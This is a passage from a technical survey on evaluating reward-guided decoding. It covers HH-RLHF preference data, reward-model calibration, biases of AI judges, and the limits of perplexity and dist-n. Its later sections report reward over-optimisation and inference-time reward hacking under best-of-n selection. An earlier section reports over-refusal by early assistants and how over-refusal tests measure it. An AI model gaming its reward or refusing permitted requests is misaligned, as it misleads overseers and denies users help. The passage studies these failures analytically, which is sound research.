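Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The rejected reply therefore counts as the better one, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

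| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model choosing among samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the feedback, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The workers used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. The researchers told them in the instructions that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

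On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would have picked the better reply about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). Many labels are therefore doubtful, although a model can still learn the general pattern from enough of them.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

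A reward model reads a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a score r. The scores of two replies to the same conversation predict which one people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

| Score gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference for the higher-scoring reply | 50% | 52% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

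Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the usual penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the preferred reply. Suppose reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. The penalty is 0.37 if the worker chose A and 1.17 if the worker chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

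The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a mean reward has no natural zero. Comparing mean rewards from different reward models is therefore meaningless, as is reporting a gain as a percentage of the starting score.

Bai and colleagues checked the predictions against workers' choices on data held out from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both aims were slightly under-confident. But the predictions were less accurate when the replies being compared were good. One reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on replies from the early assistant, but only 67% on replies from the later, better-trained models. Guided decoding favours high-scoring replies, so it relies on the reward model where its scores are least reliable. If decoding optimises the score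 too strongly, the score can rise without the replies improving.

The reward models also scored confident answers too highly. In one example the researchers wrote by hand, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits in one reply that it doesn't know. The other reply is a fluent explanation with errors, such as giving the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the second reply much higher.

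### What a gain of 0.036 means

To test PPO-MCTS on dialogue, Liu and colleagues built all their models from Meta's LLaMA 7B. They trained a reward model on both kinds of preference data, trained a policy with PPO, and then compared ways of decoding from that policy. The search ran 20 simulations per token and always chose the most visited token. Replies could be up to 256 tokens long.

The last column below applies the sigmoid formula to their published mean rewards:

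| Decoding method | Mean reward | Difference from PPO alone | Predicted preference over PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.7176 | | |
| Value model without tree search | 0.8945 | −0.823 | 30.5% |
| Tree search with the reward model instead of the value model | 1.7004 | −0.017 | 49.6% |
| PPO-MCTS | 1.7532 | +0.036 | 50.9% |

By this reading, people would prefer the PPO-MCTS reply about 51 times in 100. The two ablations are more informative. Using the value model without the search made replies much worse, and searching with the reward model, which was trained to score complete replies, did not improve them.

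In a human comparison, PPO-MCTS had a win rate 5 percentage points higher than PPO alone. Liu and colleagues don't report the two win rates, the share of ties or the number of comparisons. The appendix describes the human studies for sentiment and toxicity but not for dialogue, so it is unclear what question people answered. The result could be 52.5% to 47.5% with no ties, for example, or 32.5% to 27.5% with 40% ties. Under the sigmoid formula, a 52.5% win rate without ties would require a reward gap of 0.10, nearly three times the reported gap.

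This mismatch isn't a contradiction, because the prediction of 51% depends on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the published scores are on the scale the formula requires. Some versions of PPO rescale rewards to a standard deviation of 1. If the original standard deviation had been 3, the gap before rescaling would be 0.107 and the predicted preference 52.7%.

The reward model must also be well calibrated on the text that the search produces. This is doubtful because Liu and colleagues left reward whitening and the adaptive penalty coefficient on for this task, so the search could not include the penalty for departing from the original model. They note in the appendix that omitting this penalty raises the risk of text that exploits the reward model.

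Finally, the calculation applies the formula to an average gap, although people compare individual replies. Here are two invented cases with the same average:

| Change in reward across 100 prompts | Average change | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rise by 0.5 and 10 fall by 4.14 | +0.036 | 56% |
| 10 rise by 4.86 and 90 fall by 0.5 | +0.036 | 44% |

In the second case, the method has the higher mean reward but loses most comparisons. Publishing the reward gap for each prompt would show which case applies. The current evidence suggests a small improvement over PPO alone, far smaller than the improvement in sentiment steering.

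### How later papers evaluate dialogue

ARGS, a guided decoding method from 2024, adds a weighted reward to the logit of each candidate token. Its evaluation, which became a common template, measured mean reward, diversity, coherence, and win rate against the data set's preferred replies, with GPT-4 as the judge. Controlled Decoding and GenARM, from the same period, each trained a separate model to guide the choice of tokens. Controlled Decoding used a value model for unfinished replies, and its evaluation plotted win rates against how far the text had moved from the base model. GenARM used a reward model to score each next token, and its evaluation also used GPT-4 as the judge.

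Recent papers still use this template with newer models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses the three automatic measures from ARGS on HH-RLHF prompts, with Qwen and Llama as base models. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports mean reward, dist-2, coherence and a win rate against the base model, judged by GPT-4.1.

The two papers measure "coherence" differently. Both calculate the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Reward Shaping* compares the prompt with the reply, so a reply that merely repeats the question would score very well. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* compares neighbouring sentences within the reply, so a reply that consists of one repeated sentence would get a perfect score. The two scores are not comparable, and neither measures whether a reply makes sense.

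*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares its method, AISP, with best-of-n, which is much harder to beat than an unguided model. AISP adds random noise to the internal numbers from which the base model computes its logits. In each of 32 rounds, it generates 32 replies, scores them with a reward model, and shifts the noise towards the values that produced the best ones. It then keeps the best of all 1,024 replies. Best-of-n also chooses from 1,024 replies.

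They measured mean reward on 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts and had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs of replies, averaging over three trials. They guided the method with one of two reward models, UltraRM or Eurus, but used UltraRM to score the final replies in both cases. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF. The predicted preference again comes from the sigmoid formula, and the last column shows the share of non-tied comparisons that AISP won.

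| Base model and guiding reward model | Mean reward, best-of-1,024 | Mean reward, AISP | Predicted preference for AISP | GPT-4: win, tie, loss | AISP's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraRM | −2.62 | −2.45 | 54.2% | 41.0%, 18.0%, 41.0% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, UltraRM | −3.08 | −2.86 | 55.5% | 25.0%, 50.0%, 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, UltraRM | −2.60 | −2.18 | 60.3% | 44.0%, 19.3%, 36.7% | 54.5% |
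| Llama 3 8B, Eurus | −5.02 | −4.96 | 51.5% | 46.3%, 10.0%, 43.7% | 51.4% |
| Vicuna 7B, Eurus | −3.71 | −3.65 | 51.5% | 32.3%, 34.7%, 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Eurus | −4.82 | −4.80 | 50.5% | 47.3%, 11.0%, 41.7% | 53.1% |

AISP had the higher mean reward in all six settings, but GPT-4 preferred it in only three, with two exact draws and one narrow loss. When UltraRM both guided and scored the replies, GPT-4's preference was less clear than the reward gain would suggest. The reward gains were much smaller when Eurus guided the replies. With so few pairs, differences of a few points in GPT-4's preferences could easily be due to chance.

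The mismatch is larger on a second set of prompts, from Reddit, where the reward for Llama 3 guided by UltraRM improved from −2.38 to −1.39. Under the formula, that gap corresponds to a 73% preference, but AISP won only 55% of the comparisons, excluding ties. Kanai and colleagues describe their best gain as an improvement of about 40%, but that percentage depends on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. If every score were 10 points higher, the same gain would be 13%.

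Kanai and colleagues' results for ARGS also show how much its scores depend on the reward model. With Llama 3 and UltraRM on HH-RLHF, ARGS scored −9.27, far below best-of-n. They explain that ARGS needs scores for single tokens, while their reward models score complete replies. The low score may therefore be due more to this pairing than to ARGS itself.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also reports a much smaller lead against a stronger opponent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, its method, GGRO, won 57.3% of comparisons against the unguided Llama 3.1 8B, tied 12.7% and lost 30.0%. Against best-of-64, it won 45.3%, tied 10.0% and lost 44.7%. All these percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 prompts, in which case GGRO won 68 comparisons against best-of-64 and lost 67.

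### What AI judges add and where they go wrong

An AI judge receives a prompt, two replies and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful one or declare a tie". It can process thousands of pairs in the time people would need for a few dozen. The method has spread beyond dialogue. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026), for example, uses AI judges to compare decoding methods on creative writing and summaries.

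AI judges can favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a method whose replies always come first would get a 60% win rate without being any better. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average. It is stricter to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

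A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced the MT-Bench set of chat questions, measured this effect. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Similar answers are hard to judge, but tests of guided decoding often produce them because both replies come from the same base model.

The swap creates more ties, because every inconsistent verdict counts as a tie. Win rates are therefore not comparable between papers that treat ties differently. A method with 30% wins and 20% losses has the same 10-point lead as one with 55% wins and 45% losses, but it won a larger share of the comparisons that produced a winner (60% versus 55%).

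AI judges tend to prefer long replies, which look thorough, even when the extra text adds nothing. Reward models can have the same bias. If guidance makes replies longer, the mean reward and the win rate may both rise because of length alone, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the replies had improved. Evaluators should at least report the average reply length.

A length-controlled win rate goes further by estimating what would happen if both replies were equally long. In its simplest form, the evaluator fits

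P(win) = sigmoid(a + b × length difference)

to the judge's verdicts and then sets the length difference to zero. If a is 0.1 and the extra length contributes 0.5 on average, the win rate is about 65% before the correction and 52% after it. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, made this kind of adjustment popular, with a somewhat more detailed formula. The correction can also be unfair, since some replies are longer because they contain something useful.

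AI judges may also favor text that resembles their own. This matters most when comparing different companies' models. In guided decoding, both replies usually come from the same model, so any such bias largely cancels out. But the reward model can reintroduce it. UltraRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, so replies it guides may do better with GPT-4 as the judge than with people. Using judges from several developers reduces this risk, though they may still share some biases.

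AI judges agree with people more often when the replies differ more in quality. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and human experts chose the same winner 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, while pairs of humans agreed 81% of the time. These results support using AI judges, but they come from comparisons between different chat models, some much stronger than others. On HH-RLHF, where the replies are often closer in quality, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. An evaluation of guided decoding should therefore compare its judge's choices with people's on a sample of the reply pairs being evaluated.

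The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. The GGRO paper presents its results as evidence of better helpfulness and harmlessness, but the instructions mentioned only helpfulness. If a prompt asked for help with a robbery, such a judge might well favour the more harmful reply because it gave more useful help.

### Why one average hides the conflict

Refusing to answer is usually the easiest way to be harmless, but it does little to help the user. "I can't answer that" is a reasonable reply to someone planning a robbery, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how to remove a wasps' nest.

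Bai and colleagues found this conflict in the data itself. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models handled both aims better. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest.

The conflict also affected the assistants. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little, and they partly fixed this by including more helpfulness prompts.

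Here is an invented example of how a single average can hide the problem. Two decoding methods answer the same ordinary requests and the same provocations:

| Method | Mean reward, ordinary requests | Mean reward, provocations | Average, 50% ordinary | Average, 70% ordinary | Average, 30% ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| Forthcoming | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

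With an equal mix, the methods tie, although one is much less useful and the other much less safe. The forthcoming method wins when 70% of requests are ordinary, and the cautious one wins when 30% are. The mix in HH-RLHF depends on which parts a researcher uses. Helpfulness comparisons make up 51% of the data from the early assistant and 73% of the full set in the table above. Liu and colleagues report a single mean reward for a mixture of both kinds, so the gain of 0.036 could include a small loss on one aim.

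The simplest remedy is to report the results separately. Bai and colleagues did this for their human comparisons, so readers could see what each kind of training achieved. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, notes that an assistant trained on both aims was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone, a difference that a mixed average would have blurred.

An AI judge can also assess helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a judge that labels each reply individually as harmful or not. The judge is instructed to check whether the reply is offensive, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. This isolates harm better than a general preference does, but a model that refuses everything would get an almost perfect score.

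Over-refusal tests cover that gap with requests that sound dangerous but are safe. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Evaluators report the share of safe requests that a model refuses alongside the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Suppose guidance raises refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 95%, and refusals of safe ones from 2% to 30%. Reporting only the first change would make the guidance look like a clear success.

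Refusal rates count all refusals equally, whatever their quality. Bai and colleagues wanted assistants to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". Their data was poorly suited to teaching this skill because workers had picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so the conversations rarely included excellent answers to harmful requests. A reward model trained on such data may score a curt refusal as highly as a thoughtful one, in which case guided decoding would not favor the thoughtful one.

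## Measuring fluency and diversity automatically

The sentiment and toxicity tests use perplexity to measure fluency and dist-n to measure diversity. Both metrics take little computation, but bad text can score well on either.

### How perplexity works

A scoring model reads a finished text and computes the probability of each token, given the text before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

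perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a continuation has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −1.61, which average −1.50. The loss per token is therefore 1.50, and the perplexity is e^1.50, or 4.47. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 4.47 equally likely tokens.

One odd token can change the result a lot. If the third probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be 14.1.

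In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large and scored the text with GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family. A separate scorer is necessary because a model tends to assign high probability to the tokens it generates, so each method would have an advantage if its own model scored it. A larger model also predicts ordinary text better. But GPT-2 XL was trained on the same web pages as GPT-2 Large, so their predictions are similar in many ways.

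Low perplexity only means that the text was easy to predict. A repeated phrase gets easier to predict each time, which is how beam search gets stuck in a loop. High perplexity may result from a task that calls for unlikely text. GPT-2 Large never wrote a positive continuation for the negative prompts in the sentiment test, so such a continuation will probably have high perplexity under GPT-2 XL too. Part of the rise from 29.28 for unsteered GPT-2 to 45.83 for DExperts therefore comes from doing the task.

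The averaging method also affects the reported perplexity. If two continuations have perplexities of 20 and 500, their arithmetic mean is 260, but averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 100. The arithmetic mean can therefore depend heavily on a few very strange texts.

### Published perplexities are not on one scale

The three founding papers all name GPT-2 XL as the scorer, yet they report very different perplexities for the same unsteered model:

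| Text scored | DExperts paper (2021) | Quark paper (2022) | PPO-MCTS paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, toxicity prompts | 25.45 | 11.31 | not reported |
| GPT-2 Large, sentiment prompts | 29.28 | 11.42 | 3.50 |
| DExperts, toxicity prompts | 32.41 | 32.41 | not reported |
| PPO, toxicity prompts | not reported | 14.27 | 3.22 |

Lu and colleagues state that every baseline in Quark's tables except PPO comes from the DExperts paper. GPT-2's toxicity scores match, but its perplexity in Quark's tables is less than half the DExperts figure. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have averaged differently, used other sampling settings or included the prompt in the scored text.

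Mixing the two scales makes DExperts look much worse than it was. In Quark's table, DExperts' perplexity on the toxicity prompts is 2.9 times that of unsteered GPT-2, but in the DExperts paper it is 1.27 times. Measured against the GPT-2 figure from the same set of experiments, PPO's ratio is 1.26 and Quark's is 1.10. Quark still did best, but PPO and DExperts were about level, although the table lists PPO at 14.27 and DExperts at 32.41. These ratios are rough, since a change in the scoring procedure may not affect every method equally.

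Quark's sentiment table also seems to contain a copying error. It lists DExperts' perplexity for positive steering as 25.83, but the DExperts paper reports 45.83. The 2026 NeuroSteer paper gives GPT-2 a perplexity of 29.28, which is identical to the figure in the DExperts paper, so it was probably copied rather than measured again.

The published PPO-MCTS perplexities are probably logarithms. Taken literally, a perplexity of 3.50 would mean that GPT-2 XL gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/3.50, or 29%. That is hard to believe for sampled web text, since a perplexity of 29.28 implies a typical probability of about 3%. If 3.50 is a logarithm, the actual perplexity is e^3.50, or about 33, which is close to the DExperts figure.

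This is an inference, because the paper labels the column as perplexity and the description of Liu and colleagues' released code mentions only the decoding plugin, not an evaluation script. The base of the logarithm is also a guess. With base 2, 3.50 would correspond to a perplexity of 11.3, close to Quark's 11.42, but standard software computes the loss with natural logarithms.

Whether the published figures are perplexities or their natural logarithms changes the size of the effect. Using the value model without tree search raised the figure from 3.57 to 4.94. That would be a 38% increase if these were ordinary perplexities, but as natural logarithms they mean that perplexity rose from about 36 to 140.

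Perplexities from different scoring models aren't comparable, even when they're computed with the same formula, because the formula divides the total loss by the number of tokens and models split text into tokens differently. If two models both assign a text a total loss of 60, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the perplexities are 20.1 and 11.0.

### Dist-n and the 25 identical outputs

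Dist-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total number of words. For example, the continuations "was very good", "was very bad" and "was quite good" contain nine words and six word pairs. Five of the pairs are different, because "was very" occurs twice, so Dist-2 is 5/9, or 0.56. In the sentiment and toxicity tests, the set is the 25 continuations of one prompt, and the published score is the average over prompts.

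An ablation by Liu and colleagues shows why an evaluation needs this measure. They varied the number of simulations per token in PPO-MCTS, together with the number of candidate tokens at each node, while steering towards positive text. The fourth column assumes that the published perplexities are natural logarithms:

| Simulations and candidates | Success rate | Published perplexity | If a logarithm | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
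|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% | 2.22 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 2.32 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 2.60 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 79.0% | 2.85 | 17 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 82.9% | 3.08 | 22 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 86.7% | 3.42 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The first row has the best perplexity and almost no variety. With one candidate per step, the search can only follow the policy's most probable token, so every run on the same prompt produces the same text. The diversity scores match those of 25 identical outputs. If each output has 15 words (about 20 tokens), the set contains 14 different word pairs among 375 words, so dist-2 is 14/375, or 0.037, and dist-3 is 13/375, or 0.035.

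The success rate in the first row is also consistent with the 25 continuations for each prompt being copies. All the sentiment success rates in the paper match whole numbers of successes out of 3,200 continuations, which suggests 128 prompts with 25 continuations each. The unrounded rate in the first row, 64.06%, is 2,050 successes, which equals all 25 continuations succeeding on exactly 82 prompts.

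Ordinary sampling from the same PPO policy had a success rate of 52.4% and a published perplexity of 3.57. Without dist-n, a method that writes one fixed continuation per prompt would look better on both measures. Repeating the same continuation is a fault when a user asks for several suggestions, though someone who reads a single reply won't notice it.

Dist-n also has limitations. Random words score close to the maximum. In the DExperts experiments, PPLM had a perplexity of 142.11 when steering towards positive text, nearly five times that of GPT-2, yet its dist-2 was slightly higher, at 0.86 against 0.84. Paraphrases of one idea also count as diverse. Because dist-n is computed for each prompt and then averaged, a method could use the same 25 stock sentences for every prompt without being penalised for the repetition.

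The maximum score is below one because a text has fewer word pairs than words. For 15-word continuations, the maximum dist-3 is 13/15, or 0.87. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.85 on the toxicity prompts, so there is almost no room for improvement. Longer texts and larger sets usually contain more repeated phrases, so dist-n scores are comparable only when the number and length of the continuations are the same.

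### How likelihood can hide a serious failure

Output perplexity is calculated by running a fixed scoring model on text that a system wrote. Researchers also measure how well the steered system predicts text written by people. In principle, this second test can reveal subjects that the system has stopped writing about, which output perplexity cannot, because missing texts are never scored. But the second test can also miss these subjects, because an output filter can raise the loss only by a limited amount, as Welbl and colleagues found.

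Consider a filter that accepts or rejects complete texts. Let p(x) be the probability that the unfiltered model writes text x, a(x) the chance that the filter accepts it, and A the share of all outputs that the filter accepts. If the system keeps sampling until a text passes, it writes x with probability

q(x) = p(x) × a(x) / A

Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Since A cannot exceed 1, q(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

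−ln q(x) ≤ −ln p(x) − ln ε

The loss on a text of n tokens therefore rises by at most −ln ε, or −ln(ε)/n per token. The filter makes one decision per text, and the average spreads the cost over every token. The table shows the largest possible rise in loss per token, with the matching rise in perplexity:

| Lowest chance of acceptance | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.115 (12%) | 0.023 (2.3%) | 0.002 (0.2%) |
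| 1% | 0.230 (26%) | 0.046 (4.7%) | 0.005 (0.5%) |
| 0.1% | 0.345 (41%) | 0.069 (7.2%) | 0.007 (0.7%) |

A filter could therefore discard 999 of every 1,000 articles on some subject, and if the articles were 1,000 tokens long, perplexity on them would rise by less than 1%. Few readers of a results table would notice such a small increase.

When Welbl and colleagues kept the best of several samples, the loss on Wikipedia sentences about different gender and ethnic groups rose by 0.09 to 0.13 per token. For a sentence of 25 tokens, a rise of 0.09 makes the system about 9 times less likely to write it, and a rise of 0.13 makes it 26 times less likely (e^3.25).

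Loss can also overstate how much a model's text has worsened for readers. When Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data most strictly, their model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet human ratings of text quality changed by at most four percentage points for any detoxification method. Much of the decline was in predicting toxic text, as the researchers intended. Loss rose by 34% on the web pages that Perspective scored as most toxic and by 7% on the least toxic.

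The second test can become unusable for methods that remove unlikely tokens, as DExperts does with its nucleus cut, because a single token outside the nucleus has zero probability and makes the loss on the whole text infinite.

### Alternatives, and how they compare with human ratings

MAUVE, introduced in 2021, compares two collections of text instead of scoring single texts. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, an algorithm sorts the lists into clusters, and the score reflects how similarly human and machine texts spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the two collections look the same. Choosing the human text is difficult for guided decoding, because text successfully steered to be positive should differ from ordinary web text, and comparing the two would lower the score for successful steering.

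Grammar classifiers are trained on sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They can detect broken syntax even when the words are common. But they are designed for complete sentences, and a continuation that stops after 20 tokens is often incomplete. They also rate grammatical nonsense as acceptable.

"Coherence" has two meanings in the dialogue papers. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) uses a third, the average log-probability of a continuation under OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so reporting both may count predictability twice.

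The same study tested several measures against human ratings of 250 continuations. Qwen2.5-7B had generated these from 50 prompts taken from news and encyclopedia articles, using five decoding methods without steering. The ratings came from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025), for which two of the researchers graded each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it.

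| Measure | Correlation with average rating | With rater A | With rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Text, which combines perplexity, coherence and diversity | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Similarity to human texts in how diversity develops | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Diversity of the finished text | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Similarity to human texts in how coherence develops | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average log-probability | not reported | −0.23 | −0.05 |

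The last row is the most direct test of perplexity. Among these texts from a competent model, both raters gave slightly higher marks to those that were harder to predict, the opposite of what we would expect if lower perplexity meant better writing. But the raters judged overall quality rather than fluency, so perplexity may still detect broken grammar.

Diversity did much better. Unlike dist-n, diversity here measures how rarely a single continuation repeats its own sequences of two, three or four tokens, so a set of 25 identical texts could get a perfect score. The correlation was also weaker over short stretches. It was 0.39 when Garcés Arias scored only the first 64 tokens, and 0.55 with 128 tokens on a smaller set of longer texts. The standard sentiment and toxicity tests stop at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for repetition.

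Q*Text has the highest correlation, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is better than the simpler measures. Its 95% interval, 0.51 to 0.68, overlaps that of plain diversity, 0.38 to 0.62. The two raters' scores correlated at only 0.53 with each other, so no measure could track both closely.

MAUVE ranked the decoding methods almost in reverse:

| Decoding method | MAUVE | Average human rating |
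|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | 0.32 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Contrastive search, which penalises repetition | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| Top-k sampling | 0.05 | 2.54 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.02 | 2.69 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.7. This could be due to chance, since there are only five methods with 50 texts each, or to the prompts and some labels being included in the MAUVE input. The result is a reason not to rely on MAUVE with small samples, but it provides little evidence about how MAUVE performs with thousands of texts.

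An AI judge can rate fluency directly and can detect contradictions or sudden changes of subject that these formulas miss. But it has known biases, and if asked to rate quality in general, it may mix fluency with how well the text meets the steering goal. Asking it separately about grammar and about whether the continuation follows from the prompt would be closer to the questions human raters answer in the sentiment and toxicity tests.

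### What remains useful with fluent models

Current models rarely make the grammatical mistakes that fluency scores were meant to catch, so a small difference in perplexity between two methods is now weak evidence that one is more fluent. Perplexity under GPT-2 XL is also a poor measure of fluency for these models. GPT-2 XL was larger than the models it scored in 2021, but it is often smaller and much older than the models it scores today. It was trained before the word "Covid" existed, so it assigns high perplexity to correct sentences about the pandemic.

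Perplexity is still a useful warning sign, because strong steering can push any model into text it would not normally write, as NeuroSteer's result of 125.80 suggests. A guided model's perplexity is best compared with that of the same base model without guidance, using the same prompts, scorer and averaging. A large rise or fall is a reason to read the worst continuations, since even a fall may come from repetition. Reporting the median and the extremes as well as the mean would show whether all the text changed or only a few outputs collapsed.

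Repetition is still a practical problem. In a 2026 replication of DExperts on the smallest GPT-2, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, early runs produced repetitive text. The researchers lowered the steering strength from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated words. They list only toxicity scores, the share of safe outputs and the time per output as measures, so readers can't tell how well these changes reduced repetition. They generated one continuation per prompt, so they could not have measured variety between samples, but they could have counted repeated sequences within each text with almost no extra work.

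## Independent scorers, fair baselines and equal compute

In the sentiment and toxicity tests of PPO-MCTS, the classifier that supplied the training reward also scored the finished texts. A higher score could therefore mean better text, or only text better fitted to this classifier.

### Why a scorer can't grade its own choices

A high win rate under the scorer that selected a reply doesn't show that the reply is better. Suppose a scorer gives every text a fixed random number. Someone samples 50 replies, keeps the one with the highest number, and uses the same scorer to compare it with one fresh reply. The fresh reply wins only if its number is the highest of all 51, so the kept reply wins 50 times out of 51, or 98% of the time, although it is no better. A perfect scorer would give the same 98%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024)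 proves that n/(n + 1) is the highest win rate best-of-n can have against the base model under the scorer that made the selection.

Real scorers are partly accurate. Suppose each score is the sum of a text's true quality and an independent error, and that quality and error are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 50 texts will then score about 3.2 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.6 above average. The other half of the gain is error, because picking the highest score also favours texts that the scorer overrates. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

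In this example, quality still rises with n, but half as fast as the score. Quality falls only if the scores become misleading at the extremes. If longer answers were usually better in the scorer's training data, it may have learned to reward length. That works for ordinary answers, but strong optimisation eventually finds answers that are much too long. From then on the score rises while quality drops, which is called over-optimisation.

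### How researchers measured it

Tracking the decline requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of texts, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

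The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which was tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using a larger model to write the replies did not make over-optimisation worse.

A small flaw in the scorer can put best-of-n selection at a disadvantage. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 replies to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of replies, which it ranked in reverse. From about n = 50, a gentler selection rule tuned on the true reward scored 10% higher on that reward than best-of-n. That threshold is plausible because best-of-n picks from the faulty 5%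 whenever any sample falls there, which has a 40% chance of happening with 10 samples and a 92% chance with 50.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so if it starts to fall after rising, more samples will not raise it again. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, best-of-n falls short of the best possible system by at least 0.17 × ε × √n, where ε is the reward model's error, so quadrupling the number of samples doubles this minimum shortfall.

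The most recent measurements use much larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Growth with ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both formulas imply that extra data soon adds little to the peak. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

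None of these experiments tested guided decoding, and Gao and colleagues listed GeDi-style steering among the methods that still needed study. Guided decoding also favours high-scoring text, so over-optimisation should affect it too. But nobody can convert a safe value of n into a safe steering strength or number of simulations, so those have to be found by measuring the method itself.

### Checking with another scorer

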